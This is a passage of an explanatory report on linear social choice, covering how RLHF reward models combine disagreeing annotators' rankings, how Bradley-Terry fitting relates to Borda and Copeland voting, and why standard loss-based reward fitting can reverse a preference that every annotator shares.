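# Linear social choice: aggregating conflicting human feedback into a reward function

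## What problem does linear social choice try to solve?

Linear social choice is a branch of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a collective decision. It deals with the case in which every option has a list of numerical features, each person ranks the options by some weighted sum of those features, and the collective ranking must also come from a weighted sum. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and the framework with reward models in mind. A reward model is a scoring function that AI developers fit to human judgments and then use to steer chatbots and other language models. The people who supply those judgments often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer a single score. The aim of linear social choice is to determine which ways of combining their opinions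 into that score are defensible.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Nobody can write down in full how a chatbot ought to behave, but most people can say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers pool these choices to fit a reward model, a function r that assigns a number to any prompt and response. They then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described RLHF as the main method by which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their models more capable and controllable.

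The fitting step needs some link between rewards and choices. Developers most often use the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

Pr(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of one gives a the win about 73% of the time, and a gap of two about 88%. Maximum likelihood then picks the rewards under which the annotators' actual choices have the highest joint probability. Multiply the probabilities over all comparisons, take the logarithm and flip the sign, and the task becomes one of minimising a sum of penalties. Each comparison contributes

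ln(1 + e^x),

where x is the reward of the rejected response minus the reward of the preferred one. A reward model that puts the preferred response ahead by two points pays 0.13 for that comparison, and one that puts it behind by two points pays 2.13.

This sum depends only on the number of votes each way, not on who cast them. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer a to b and the data contain nothing else, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every annotator wavered and picked a with probability 0.7, or 70 people firmly wanted a and 30 firmly wanted b.

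The next stage of training can turn this modest gap into a large one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) works through an idealised version of the objective, in which training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β·r) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the response's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours responses with higher rewards. If a and b start out equally likely and β is 5, the odds of a over b become (70/30)^5, or roughly 69 to 1. Users would then see b less than 2% of the time, even though 30% of the annotators preferred it.

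### Noise or disagreement

Whether that outcome is good depends on why the 30 annotators chose b. If the question was which of two summaries gets the date of a treaty right, they made a mistake, and everyone should want a system that nearly always gives the other answer. Maximum likelihood suits this situation because there is a true reward, each comparison is a noisy measurement of it, and more comparisons bring the estimate closer. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (a short paper with the same title as the one she wrote with Ge), traces this assumption to the random utility model, the general family that includes BTL, which assumes that people share a common, unobservable truth and report it with errors.

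But if the question was whether a chatbot should make jokes about religion, the 30 may have made no error, but care about different things from the 70. In that case, there is no true reward for the estimate to converge on, so the usual argument for maximum likelihood no longer applies. The procedure still returns rewards, which are a compromise between the 70 and the 30 on terms that nobody chose and that appear nowhere in the training code. Conitzer and colleagues call this a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

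The argument shows only that the standard justification does not cover the compromise, not that the compromise is bad. Real annotation data presumably contain both mistakes and differences in values, and pooled vote counts do not distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues grant that methods of this kind have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. The problem is confined to questions on which people differ by background or culture. For those questions, we need another standard for judging ways of combining preferences, and social choice theorists have been proposing such standards since the eighteenth century.

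### Voting rules and Arrow's method

Social choice theorists call the people voters and the options candidates. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings, and an aggregation rule maps any profile to a collective decision, which may be a single winner or a full ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785 that the obvious rule, ranking one candidate above another whenever most voters do, can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the smallest example. One voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

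Annotators' majority preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward function must contradict at least one of these majorities, because it scores each option with a number and numbers have an order. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) simulated a population with cyclic preferences choosing among colours. The policy trained with RLHF returned the same colour every time, and they report that the choice of colour was arbitrary.

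Condorcet and his successors mostly took particular voting procedures and studied how they behaved. Kenneth Arrow, in 1951, worked from the other end: write down the properties that a rule ought to have, then find out which rules have them. People call this the axiomatic method, though Arrow's axioms are not self-evident truths like those of geometry. He regarded them as value judgments, open to dispute. His own list required a rule to

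- accept any combination of individual rankings;
- always return an ordering, never a cycle;
- rank x above y whenever every voter does;
- give no single voter the power to dictate the result;
- settle the order of x and y by looking only at how voters rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more candidates. The usual response is to drop the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and let the other candidates influence how x and y compare. Many rules then become available. Three of them recur throughout the work on linear social choice, and a seven-voter example from Endriss (2017), in *Voting Rules*, distinguishes two of them from the third.

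| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| 2 | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| 1 | B ≻ A ≻ C |
| 1 | C ≻ A ≻ B |

In pairwise comparisons, A beats B 4 to 3, A beats C 4 to 3, and B beats C 6 to 1.

The **Borda** rule ranks candidates by total points. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Here B gets 9 points, A gets 8 and C gets 4, so the ranking is B, A, C.

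Under **Copeland**, a candidate's score is the number of rivals it beats in a pairwise majority vote, regardless of margin. A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so the ranking is A, B, C.

The **Kemeny rule** picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one voter ordering one pair of candidates differently from the ranking. A, B, C has 7 disagreements (3 + 3 + 1) and the runner-up, B, A, C, has 8, so the result is again A, B, C.

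Borda passes over A, who beats every rival head to head, because A's two victories are narrow and B's one victory is a landslide. Endriss points out that any scheme that gives more points for first place than for second, and more for second than for third, elects B on this profile. This could be seen as a defect of Borda or as a sign that B is the better compromise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that the dispute is still unsettled after more than two centuries. The choice of rule can matter even more. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters and three candidates on which Borda puts C first, instant-runoff voting puts A first, and ranked pairs, another well-known method, puts B first.

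### Reward fitting as a voting rule

This matters for RLHF because fitting a BTL reward model is itself a voting rule, at least in an idealised setting. Suppose that developers know exactly what share of annotators prefers each response to each other response, and can assign each response any reward, independently of the others. Then, as Halpern and colleagues explain, the fitted rewards rank the responses in Borda order. When the loss is minimised, the BTL formula's average predicted chance that a response beats a random rival equals the share of such contests it actually wins, which is its Borda score up to scaling. That predicted chance rises with the response's reward, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda score. The underlying identity goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

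For the seven voters above, with every pair compared equally often, the fit gives B a reward of about 1.02, A about 0.82 and C zero. A language model trained on those rewards would lean towards B, against the wishes of four of the seven annotators. Developers often replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label and discard the margin as noise, without presenting this as a choice between voting rules. According to Halpern and colleagues, the same fitting procedure then yields the Copeland ranking, which would put A first.

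So a decision about data cleaning can change the voting rule. Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable against most alternatives and ranks polarising ones lower, which critics have long complained rewards blandness. Copeland favours responses that win majorities, however thin. Whichever rule one prefers, it seems better to choose it deliberately than to let data cleaning determine it.

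A reward model is meant to score responses that no annotator has seen, but it cannot do this in the idealised setting, where every response has its own free reward. In practice, one formula with shared parameters produces all the rewards, so changing one reward changes others. As a later section explains, a BTL reward with shared parameters can violate a unanimous preference, which Borda never does.

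### How the framework arose

Several groups noticed the connection between RLHF and voting at about the same time. In October 2023, *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a theorem of Amartya Sen's to RLHF. By Sen's theorem, no rule can accept every profile, respect unanimity and still let at least two people each decide some matter by their own preference. That December, social choice theorists and AI researchers met at a workshop in Berkeley, and their discussions led to the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, who argued that developers should make the aggregation step explicit. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt and a stated voting rule merges the rankings before anyone fits a reward. In another, a model predicts how each individual would rate a response, and a stated rule combines the predictions for a representative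 sample of the people affected.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, looked more closely at where the analogy between elections and RLHF fails. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and the theory usually assumes that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the candidates are all possible prompts paired with all possible responses. Each annotator sees only a few, the annotators may not resemble the wider population, and the output has to be a score for any candidate. Dai and Fleisig split the task into two problems, generalising from the responses people have judged to those they have not, and aggregating the judgments of people who disagree. They observed that RLHF research had worked almost entirely on the first. To treat both together, they represented each candidate as a list of features and each voter's reward as linear in those features, which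 is nearly the same model that Ge and colleagues were developing independently. They also warned against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that public input into AI is hopeless, since the properties a rule should have depend on the decision being made.

Ge and colleagues worked on their paper from September 2023 to May 2024 and cite nine related papers that appeared in those eight months. The position papers among them had no theorems and the technical ones did not use axioms, so Ge and colleagues set out to supply both. They asked which axioms the aggregation methods in existing RLHF algorithms satisfy, and whether other methods offer stronger guarantees. They found that BTL fitting fails even to respect unanimity when rewards are linear, and that a modified Copeland rule offers stronger guarantees. They stressed that these results are theoretical and that they had not tried to outperform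 existing RLHF methods.

Two years later, the subject is large enough for a survey by Halpern and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the 2024 paper. They cover the voting rules implicit in current training methods, the ways those rules fail, and alternatives, including some that don't use a scalar reward. They treat the linear model as a convenient special case. It describes a reward model in which only the last layer learns and the features stay fixed, whereas many developers train the features too. Work on the linear case continues. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) starts from the model of Ge and colleagues and, unusually for this literature, tests its method on real annotators' preferences.

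The survey also cautions that a language model can violate some axioms even if the reward function used to train it satisfies all of them. This caution applies to nearly every theorem in the field, and it matters because users interact with the trained model rather than the reward function.

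## How does the linear model differ from classical preference aggregation?

In classical social choice, candidates are only names, so voters can rank them in any order and a rule can return any ranking. In the model of Ge and colleagues, each candidate also has a position in space, which limits both the rankings voters can hold and those a rule can return.

### The model

Suppose there are m candidates and n voters. Each candidate c is a prompt with one response, described by a feature vector x_c of d numbers. In practice, these numbers come from an embedding, a language model's internal representation of the text. A parameter vector θ contains d weights, one for each feature. The reward of c is the inner product of θ and x_c, which is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

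r_θ(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩

Each voter has their own parameter vector and ranks the candidates by the rewards it gives. Nobody observes these vectors. A linear rank aggregation rule takes only the voters' rankings as input, and it must return a ranking that some parameter vector θ produces.

Suppose four responses to a medical question are described by two features, detail and caution. One voter weights detail three times as heavily as caution, and another does the reverse.

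| Response | Detail | Caution | Reward with θ = (3, 1) | Reward with θ = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The first voter ranks the responses A, D, B, C, and the second ranks them B, D, A, C. Both put D second, and no voter in this model can put D first. D's features are the average of the other three responses' features, so its reward is the average of their rewards, whatever the weights. An average cannot be higher than all the numbers that go into it, or lower than all of them. A voter who liked D best because it has some detail and some caution, but not too much of either, could not express that preference through weights on these two features.

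### How pairs of candidates divide up the weights

A voter prefers A to B when ⟨θ, x_A − x_B⟩ is positive. In the example, x_A − x_B is (6, −6), so a voter prefers A exactly when their weight on detail exceeds their weight on caution. If we draw every possible θ as a point in the plane, the line where the two weights are equal separates the voters who prefer A from those who prefer B. With d features, the boundary is a hyperplane (the counterpart of a line or a plane in higher dimensions). It passes through the origin at right angles to x_A − x_B and divides the space of weights into two half-spaces.

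Every pair of candidates contributes one such boundary, and together the boundaries carve the space into regions. Within a region, no pair changes order, so every θ there produces the same ranking. For voters who put positive weight on both features, the example has four regions:

| Weight on caution, compared with detail | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Less than half | A, D, B, C |
| Between half and equal | A, B, D, C |
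| Between equal and double | B, A, D, C |
| More than double | B, D, A, C |

Each region is a wedge with its tip at the origin, because doubling all the weights doubles all the rewards without changing their order. A ranking is feasible if it has its own region, meaning that some θ produces it without ties. Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's ranking is feasible.

If weights can be negative, the six pairs of candidates give six lines through the origin, which divide the plane into 12 wedges. There are 24 ways to order four candidates, and 12 of them place D first or last. The other 12 are the feasible rankings.

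### How many rankings are feasible

With a single feature, the candidates lie on a line, and the only choice is which end to prefer. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, three candidates are at positions 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from right to left and a negative weight from left to right, so two of the six rankings are feasible.

With two features, m candidates form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair gives a line through the origin, and these lines divide the plane into m(m − 1) wedges, one for each feasible ranking. Ten candidates therefore have 90 feasible rankings out of 3,628,800. This count holds for points in general position, which rules out special alignments. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) defines general position as no three points on a line, no four in a plane and so on. That condition is slightly too weak. The four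 corners of a square satisfy it, but opposite sides are parallel and give the same line, so only 8 rankings are feasible instead of 12.

Cover described the problem as counting the ways in which an art judge can rank paintings by taking weighted averages of their attributes. If Q(m, d) is the number of feasible rankings of m candidates with d features, then

Q(m + 1, d) = Q(m, d) + m · Q(m, d − 1).

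To see why, add one candidate to the existing m. This creates m new boundaries, one for the newcomer's tie with each existing candidate. Each new boundary is a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the old boundaries cut into Q(m, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. Two new boundaries never cross inside an old region. Where the newcomer ties with both a and b, a and b also tie with each other, and those points already lie on an old boundary. The splits therefore simply add up. Starting from two rankings whenever there is one feature or there are two candidates, the formula fills in every other case. Smith (2014), who worked on the same problem before he came across Cover's paper, tabulates the results. For ten candidates they are:

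| Features (d) | Feasible rankings | Share of all 3,628,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 557,640 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

For a fixed number of features, the count is at most m^O(d), or m raised to a power proportional to d. The number of all rankings, m!, eventually exceeds any such power as m grows. H. W. Gould showed in 1974 that the exact count is a sum of Stirling numbers, which count permutations by their number of cycles.

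Once d reaches m − 1, every ranking is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues write that most rankings are unavailable whenever m is greater than d + 1, which overstates the restriction near the threshold. With ten candidates and eight features, for example, 80% of rankings are still feasible. But their claim is close to the truth when there are many candidates. Cover's formula implies that with a thousand candidates, it takes roughly 990 features to make half of all rankings feasible.

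This affects how much the restriction matters in practice. A reward model may have thousands of features, and annotators typically compare only a few responses to any one prompt, so some θ can usually produce any given ranking of those responses. But the same θ must also score the responses to every other prompt, and across all prompts there are far more candidates than features.

The number of feasible rankings depends only on m and d, but which rankings are feasible depends on where the candidates are. Cover illustrated this with two arrangements of four points in the plane, each with 12 feasible rankings. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, as D does, it can never come first. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, any of them can come first.

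### Testing a ranking

Nobody needs to list all the regions to find out whether a particular ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues use a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Find a θ such that

r_θ(a) ≥ r_θ(b) + 1 for every pair in which the ranking places a above b.

The 1 is arbitrary, because if θ ranks every pair correctly by some positive margin, multiplying it by a large enough number makes every margin at least 1. A full ranking needs only m − 1 inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours. The same test works for an incomplete list of comparisons, so it can also be used to check, for example, whether any feasible ranking puts a given candidate first.

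For D in the medical example, the inequalities would be r(D) ≥ r(A) + 1, r(D) ≥ r(B) + 1 and r(D) ≥ r(C) + 1. Adding them gives 3r(D) ≥ r(A) + r(B) + r(C) + 3. But r(A) + r(B) + r(C) always equals 3r(D), so this reduces to 0 ≥ 3, and no solution exists. When a ranking is feasible, the program also returns a θ, which gives a usable reward function.

### The axioms

Ge and colleagues adapt five axioms from classical voting theory.

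- **Pareto optimality (PO).** If every voter prefers a to b, the output ranks a above b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency (PMC).** Suppose that one ranking agrees with more than half of the voters on every pair of candidates. If that ranking is feasible, the output is that ranking.
- **Majority consistency.** If more than half of the voters rank a first, the output ranks a first.
- **Winner monotonicity.** If the output ranks a first and some voter then moves a up in their own ranking, the output still ranks a first.
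- **Separability.** If the rule returns the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it also returns that ranking for the two groups combined.

PO is the least controversial of these, but it is also quite weak, since a rule that always copies the same voter satisfies it. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out that unanimity also becomes rarer as the number of voters grows. They suggest a different use for the model, in which the voters are a handful of written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one response is better than another on all of the principles, it seems hard to justify giving it a lower reward.

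Majority consistency is more disputed. The Borda count violates it even in ordinary elections, as Shah notes in his lecture slides on voting. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B gets 7 points and A gets 6, although a majority ranks A first.

Only PMC includes the condition "if that ranking is feasible". PO does not need it because every voter's ranking is feasible and respects all unanimous preferences, so an acceptable output always exists. Majority consistency does not need it either, because if most voters rank a first, their own rankings show that some θ ranks a first. PMC needs the condition because a ranking made up of majority preferences may not match any voter's ranking, so it is not guaranteed to be feasible.

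Winner monotonicity is weaker in the linear model than in an ordinary election because it applies only when the voter's new ranking is also feasible. In the medical example, a voter who ranks A, D, B, C cannot move D to the top, so the axiom places no condition on that change.

### Three differences from an ordinary election

**The model restricts what voters can submit.** Arrow required a rule to accept any combination of rankings, whereas a linear rule has to handle only feasible ones, so its behavior on impossible profiles doesn't matter. Condorcet cycles can still occur under this restriction. In the medical example, voters with weights (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −2) form the standard cycle, ranking the first three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B respectively. The restriction is also an empirical assumption about people, which a later section compares with data.

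**The model restricts what the rule can return.** Borda, Copeland and Kemeny calculate their rankings from the votes alone, with no reference to the features, so nothing ensures that the result is feasible. Add a third voter to the two in the medical example, with weights (−2, −3), who would rather have neither detail nor caution. The three rankings are then:

- A, D, B, C
- B, D, A, C
- C, D, A, B

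D beats each of the others by two votes to one. Copeland, Kemeny and Borda all return the ranking D, A, B, C, which no linear reward can produce. The Borda scores are 6 for D, 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C.

The obvious repair is to choose the best feasible ranking by the rule's own standard. For Kemeny, that is the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters. Ge and colleagues proved that this version keeps separability and PMC but loses PO. In an ordinary election, Kemeny never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b and a ranking has b above a, swapping the two always reduces the number of disagreements. When only some rankings are feasible, the swapped ranking may not be among them, so the proof no longer works. Restricting a known rule's outputs can therefore remove its guarantees, and researchers have to check each axiom again. LCPO, the modified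 Copeland rule of Ge and colleagues, does satisfy PO.

Earlier work without features supports the view that the restriction on outputs is the cause. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) tested learned rewards against the axioms of Pareto optimality, monotonicity, pairwise majority consistency and separability, and allowed each candidate any reward. According to Ge and colleagues, BTL fitting satisfies Pareto optimality under those conditions.

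**The result has to extend to candidates that nobody has compared.** The votes on old candidates partly determine how the reward function scores new ones. Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, gives an example with five candidates and three features, here labelled P to T:

| Candidate | Features |
|---|---|
| P | (20, 0, 0) |
| Q | (0, 20, 0) |
| R | (0, 10, 10) |
| S | (0, 0, 1) |
| T | (1, 0, 0) |

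Ranking P above Q requires θ₁ > θ₂. Ranking Q above R requires 20θ₂ > 10θ₂ + 10θ₃, which simplifies to θ₂ > θ₃. Together these give θ₁ > θ₃, so a rule that returns the ranking P, Q, R must also rank T above S, even if no annotator has seen either of them.

Ge and colleagues define PO only over the candidates in the voters' rankings. Hollender and Kraiczy extend it to all possible candidates, and replace complete rankings with whatever comparisons each voter has made. Their version requires the reward function to rank a above b if every voter would prefer a to b, even if no one has compared them. They state the axiom in terms of directions because a linear voter's preference between a and b depends only on the direction of x_a − x_b.

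This version is much more demanding. If all voters agree on at least one direction, it holds only if θ is a weighted sum of the voters' parameter vectors with no negative weights, by Farkas's lemma (a basic result about linear inequalities). A developer who knew those vectors could satisfy it by averaging them, but the developer has only comparisons, which narrow each voter's vector down to a region.

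### A majority winner that no linear reward can put first

In the four-response example, one voter disliked both features. A seven-candidate example by Ge and colleagues shows that the same problem can arise when all voters want more of every feature and disagree only about emphasis. There are three features. Six candidates sit at the ends of the three axes: c₁⁺, c₂⁺ and c₃⁺ each score 1 on one feature, and c₁⁻, c₂⁻ and c₃⁻ each score −1 on one. The seventh, a*, scores a quarter on each. The three voters each care mostly about a different feature. With one choice of weights that fits their construction, the rewards are:

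| Candidate | Features | Voter 1: (1, 0.2, 0.1) | Voter 2: (0.2, 1, 0.1) | Voter 3: (0.2, 0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a* | (¼, ¼, ¼) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| c₁⁺ | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c₂⁺ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| c₃⁺ | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| c₁⁻ | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| c₂⁻ | (0, −1, 0) | −0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| c₃⁻ | (0, 0, −1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Every voter ranks their own specialist first and a* second. So a* beats each of c₁⁺, c₂⁺ and c₃⁺ by two votes to one, and beats the other three candidates unanimously. The remaining majorities are consistent too, and the full majority ranking is

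a*, c₁⁺, c₂⁺, c₃⁺, c₃⁻, c₂⁻, c₁⁻.

There is no cycle here, and in an ordinary election both Copeland and Kemeny would return this ranking.

No linear reward can rank a* first. The reward of a* is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight. The candidate on that feature's axis whose sign matches the weight has a reward equal to that absolute weight, so it always beats a*. The six candidates are the corners of an octahedron with a* inside it, and a linear function reaches its maximum over the octahedron at a corner.

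Averaging the voters' weights gives about (0.47, 0.43, 0.40), under which a* has a reward of 0.325 and ranks fourth, behind all three specialists. a* can reach second place if θ favours one feature heavily, as each voter's own weights do. If a* is a balanced answer that everybody finds acceptable, a linear reward can come closest to the majority's view of it only by giving the most weight to the feature that one faction cares about most.

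Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) does not apply here because the majority ranking is infeasible, but a rule must still return a ranking. Ge and colleagues extended the construction to nine candidates and proved that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority vote must sometimes violate Pareto optimality (PO).

### Restricted preferences in classical theory

Social choice theorists have long studied elections in which voters can hold only some rankings, and Hollender and Kraiczy regard this work as the closest classical counterpart to linear social choice. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys it. Theorists usually restrict the rankings to escape impossibility theorems. For example, voters choosing a tax rate may each have a favourite rate and like other rates less the further they are from it on either side.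 Such preferences are called single-peaked, and with an odd number of voters they never produce a majority cycle.

Euclidean preferences are closer to the linear model. A profile is d-Euclidean if we can place every voter and candidate at a point in d-dimensional space so that each voter prefers nearer candidates. A voter's point is their ideal, so they can dislike too much of something as well as too little. Linear preferences are the limiting case in which the ideal point is infinitely far away, so more of a good feature is always better. This limit excludes many rankings. By Smith's count, ten candidates in the plane have 916 Euclidean rankings but only 90 linear ones.

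Cover showed that if each candidate's feature vector also includes half its squared distance from the origin, every ranking by distance from an ideal point becomes a linear ranking. In the medical example, this extra feature is 18 for A and B, 0 for C and 4 for D. The weights (2, 2, −1) then give D a reward of 4, C a reward of 0, and A and B −6 each, so D can now come first. Whether a ranking is feasible therefore depends on which features the developers use, as well as on what people want.

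In the literature on Euclidean preferences, researchers look for a placement of the candidates that fits the votes. Elkind and colleagues explain that, for m candidates, such a placement always exists in m − 1 dimensions. In linear social choice, the embedding fixes the candidates' positions before anyone votes. Majority cycles can occur in both models once there are two or more dimensions.

When the majority preferences among single-peaked voters form a ranking, that ranking is also single-peaked, so a rule that can return only single-peaked rankings can still follow the majority. With linear preferences, the majority ranking can be one that no linear voter could hold, as the seven-candidate example shows.

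## Why can a standard reward model reverse a preference that every annotator shares?

Sometimes no choice of weights makes a linear reward match the majority's ranking. But a linear reward can always respect unanimous preferences, a property called Pareto optimality (PO), because copying any one annotator's ranking does so. Even so, the standard way of fitting a reward can score a response below one that every annotator likes less.

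Sampling error does not cause this. The reversal can happen even when the developer knows every voter's complete ranking. Adding more voters in the same proportions multiplies the loss by a constant, so the fitted reward does not change.

### The theorem

The result concerns loss-based rules, which generalise Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) fitting. They keep its x, the rejected candidate's reward minus the preferred one's, but allow other penalties ℓ(x) in place of ln(1 + e^x). Such a rule picks the weights with the lowest total,

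L(θ) = Σ n(a ≻ b) · ℓ(r_θ(b) − r_θ(a)),

where n(a ≻ b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b, and the sum runs over all pairs in both orders.

Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues applies to any nonnegative loss ℓ that takes a value below ℓ(0) somewhere. If ℓ is also either

- nondecreasing and convex, or
- strictly convex, whether or not it is nondecreasing,

then every linear rank aggregation rule that minimises ℓ fails both PO and pairwise majority consistency (PMC).

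A loss function is nondecreasing if a larger error never gives a smaller loss. It is convex if each further unit of error adds at least as much loss as the one before, and strictly convex if each unit adds more. The loss functions that developers usually use meet these conditions.

| Loss | ℓ(x) | ℓ(0) | Lower limit | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (BTL) | ln(1 + e^x) | 0.69 | 0 | Yes |
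| Hinge | max(0, 1 + x) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Exponential | e^x | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | No |

The theorem does not cover the ReLU loss because that loss has a trivial minimum. Setting every weight to zero makes all rewards equal and minimises the loss, so minimising it does not determine how to rank the candidates. The theorem also does not cover a loss that counts disagreements, because that loss is not convex. But minimising the count is the linear version of Kemeny, which, as noted earlier, also fails PO.

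The cross-entropy loss may have no minimum. If all voters submit the same ranking, for example, doubling the weights that produce it always lowers the loss. Ge and colleagues therefore allow the rule to return any ranking whose weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit.

"Fails" here means that the rule gives the wrong answer for at least one set of candidates and voters, and the proof constructs such a set.

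### An example with six candidates

The layout below follows Ge and colleagues' construction. The numbers, including every fitted reward in the rest of this section, are illustrative and were calculated for this report.

Two voters have weights (1, 4) and a third has weights (−1, 0). There are three main candidates, a, b and c, each with a near-copy.

| Candidate | Features | Reward for voters 1 and 2 | Reward for voter 3 | Fitted BTL reward |
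|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two voters rank the candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. These two rankings differ on 14 of the 15 pairs, but all three voters prefer c′ to c.

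The BTL fit to all 15 pairs has weights of about (0.42, 0.09), which give c′ a reward of −0.04 and c a reward of zero. The fitted ranking is therefore a, a′, b, b′, c, c′. It differs from the majority's ranking only in placing c above c′, the one pair on which all three voters agree, since they all prefer c′. This reversal violates PO. The fit also violates PMC, because two of the three voters submitted the same feasible ranking and the rule did not return it.

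The reward model scores c′ at least as high as c only if the second weight is at least twice the first. The best weights that meet this condition are about (0.22, 0.44), with a total loss of 29.49, compared with 29.39 for the unrestricted fit. They lower the loss on c′ and c from 2.14 to 2.08, but raise the combined loss on the other 14 pairs by 0.15. Minimising the total loss therefore ranks c above c′, even though every annotator prefers c′.

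### How the proof works

**The core.** The proof begins with a, b and c alone. A share p of the voters, more than half, ranks them a, b, c, and the rest rank them c, b, a. Because c sits at the origin, its reward is always zero, and only r(a) and r(b) remain to choose. Every pair has the same split of votes, so every pair has the same penalty as a function of its reward gap,

g(x) = p · ℓ(−x) + (1 − p) · ℓ(x),

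where x is the majority's favourite minus the other candidate. The total is g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(a)) + g(r(b)).

For a fixed r(a), the gap between a and b and the gap between b and c must add up to r(a). Since g is convex, splitting r(a) evenly between them is at least as good as any other split, so some optimal reward function places b exactly halfway between a and c. With cross-entropy loss and two-thirds of the voters in the majority, the optimal rewards for a, b and c are 0.94, 0.47 and 0.

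The candidates' positions now cause the reversal. The first features of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, evenly spaced like the optimal rewards, so a weight of 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second reproduces those rewards exactly. In the six-candidate example, the two majority voters care four times as much about the second feature as the first. Their rewards for a, b and c are 6, 5 and 0, which are far from evenly spaced, but the rule's only input is their rankings, which don't show the spacing.

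For a general loss, the optimum may not be unique, so Ge and colleagues prove a weaker result, which is sufficient. For a suitable p, every optimal θ has a first weight above some positive number A₃ and a second weight below some number A₄. The suitable values of p depend on the loss. With cross-entropy, any majority short of unanimity works. With hinge loss, the majority must be larger than two-thirds, because otherwise some optimal reward functions depend only on the second feature, and these would respect the preference for c′.

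**The near-copies.** The next step is to add a copy of each candidate. Those of a and b move by (−ε, 0) and that of c moves by (−ε, δε), where ε is small and δ is between 0 and 1. In the example, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. The reward of c′ is then

ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂).

A voter with a large enough second weight prefers c′ to c, and so does a voter with weights (−1, 0). But if δ is small enough that δA₄ < A₃, every θ that is optimal for the core gives c′ a negative reward. The core's fitted reward therefore penalises the direction from c to c′, even though all voters approve of it.

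**Continuity.** What remains is to show that adding the copies does not move the fit too far. Suppose that ε is zero, so that each copy sits exactly on its original. Every comparison from the core now appears four times, once for each combination of originals and copies. The three pairs made up of a candidate and its own copy have equal rewards whatever the weights are, so they add a constant. The total loss is

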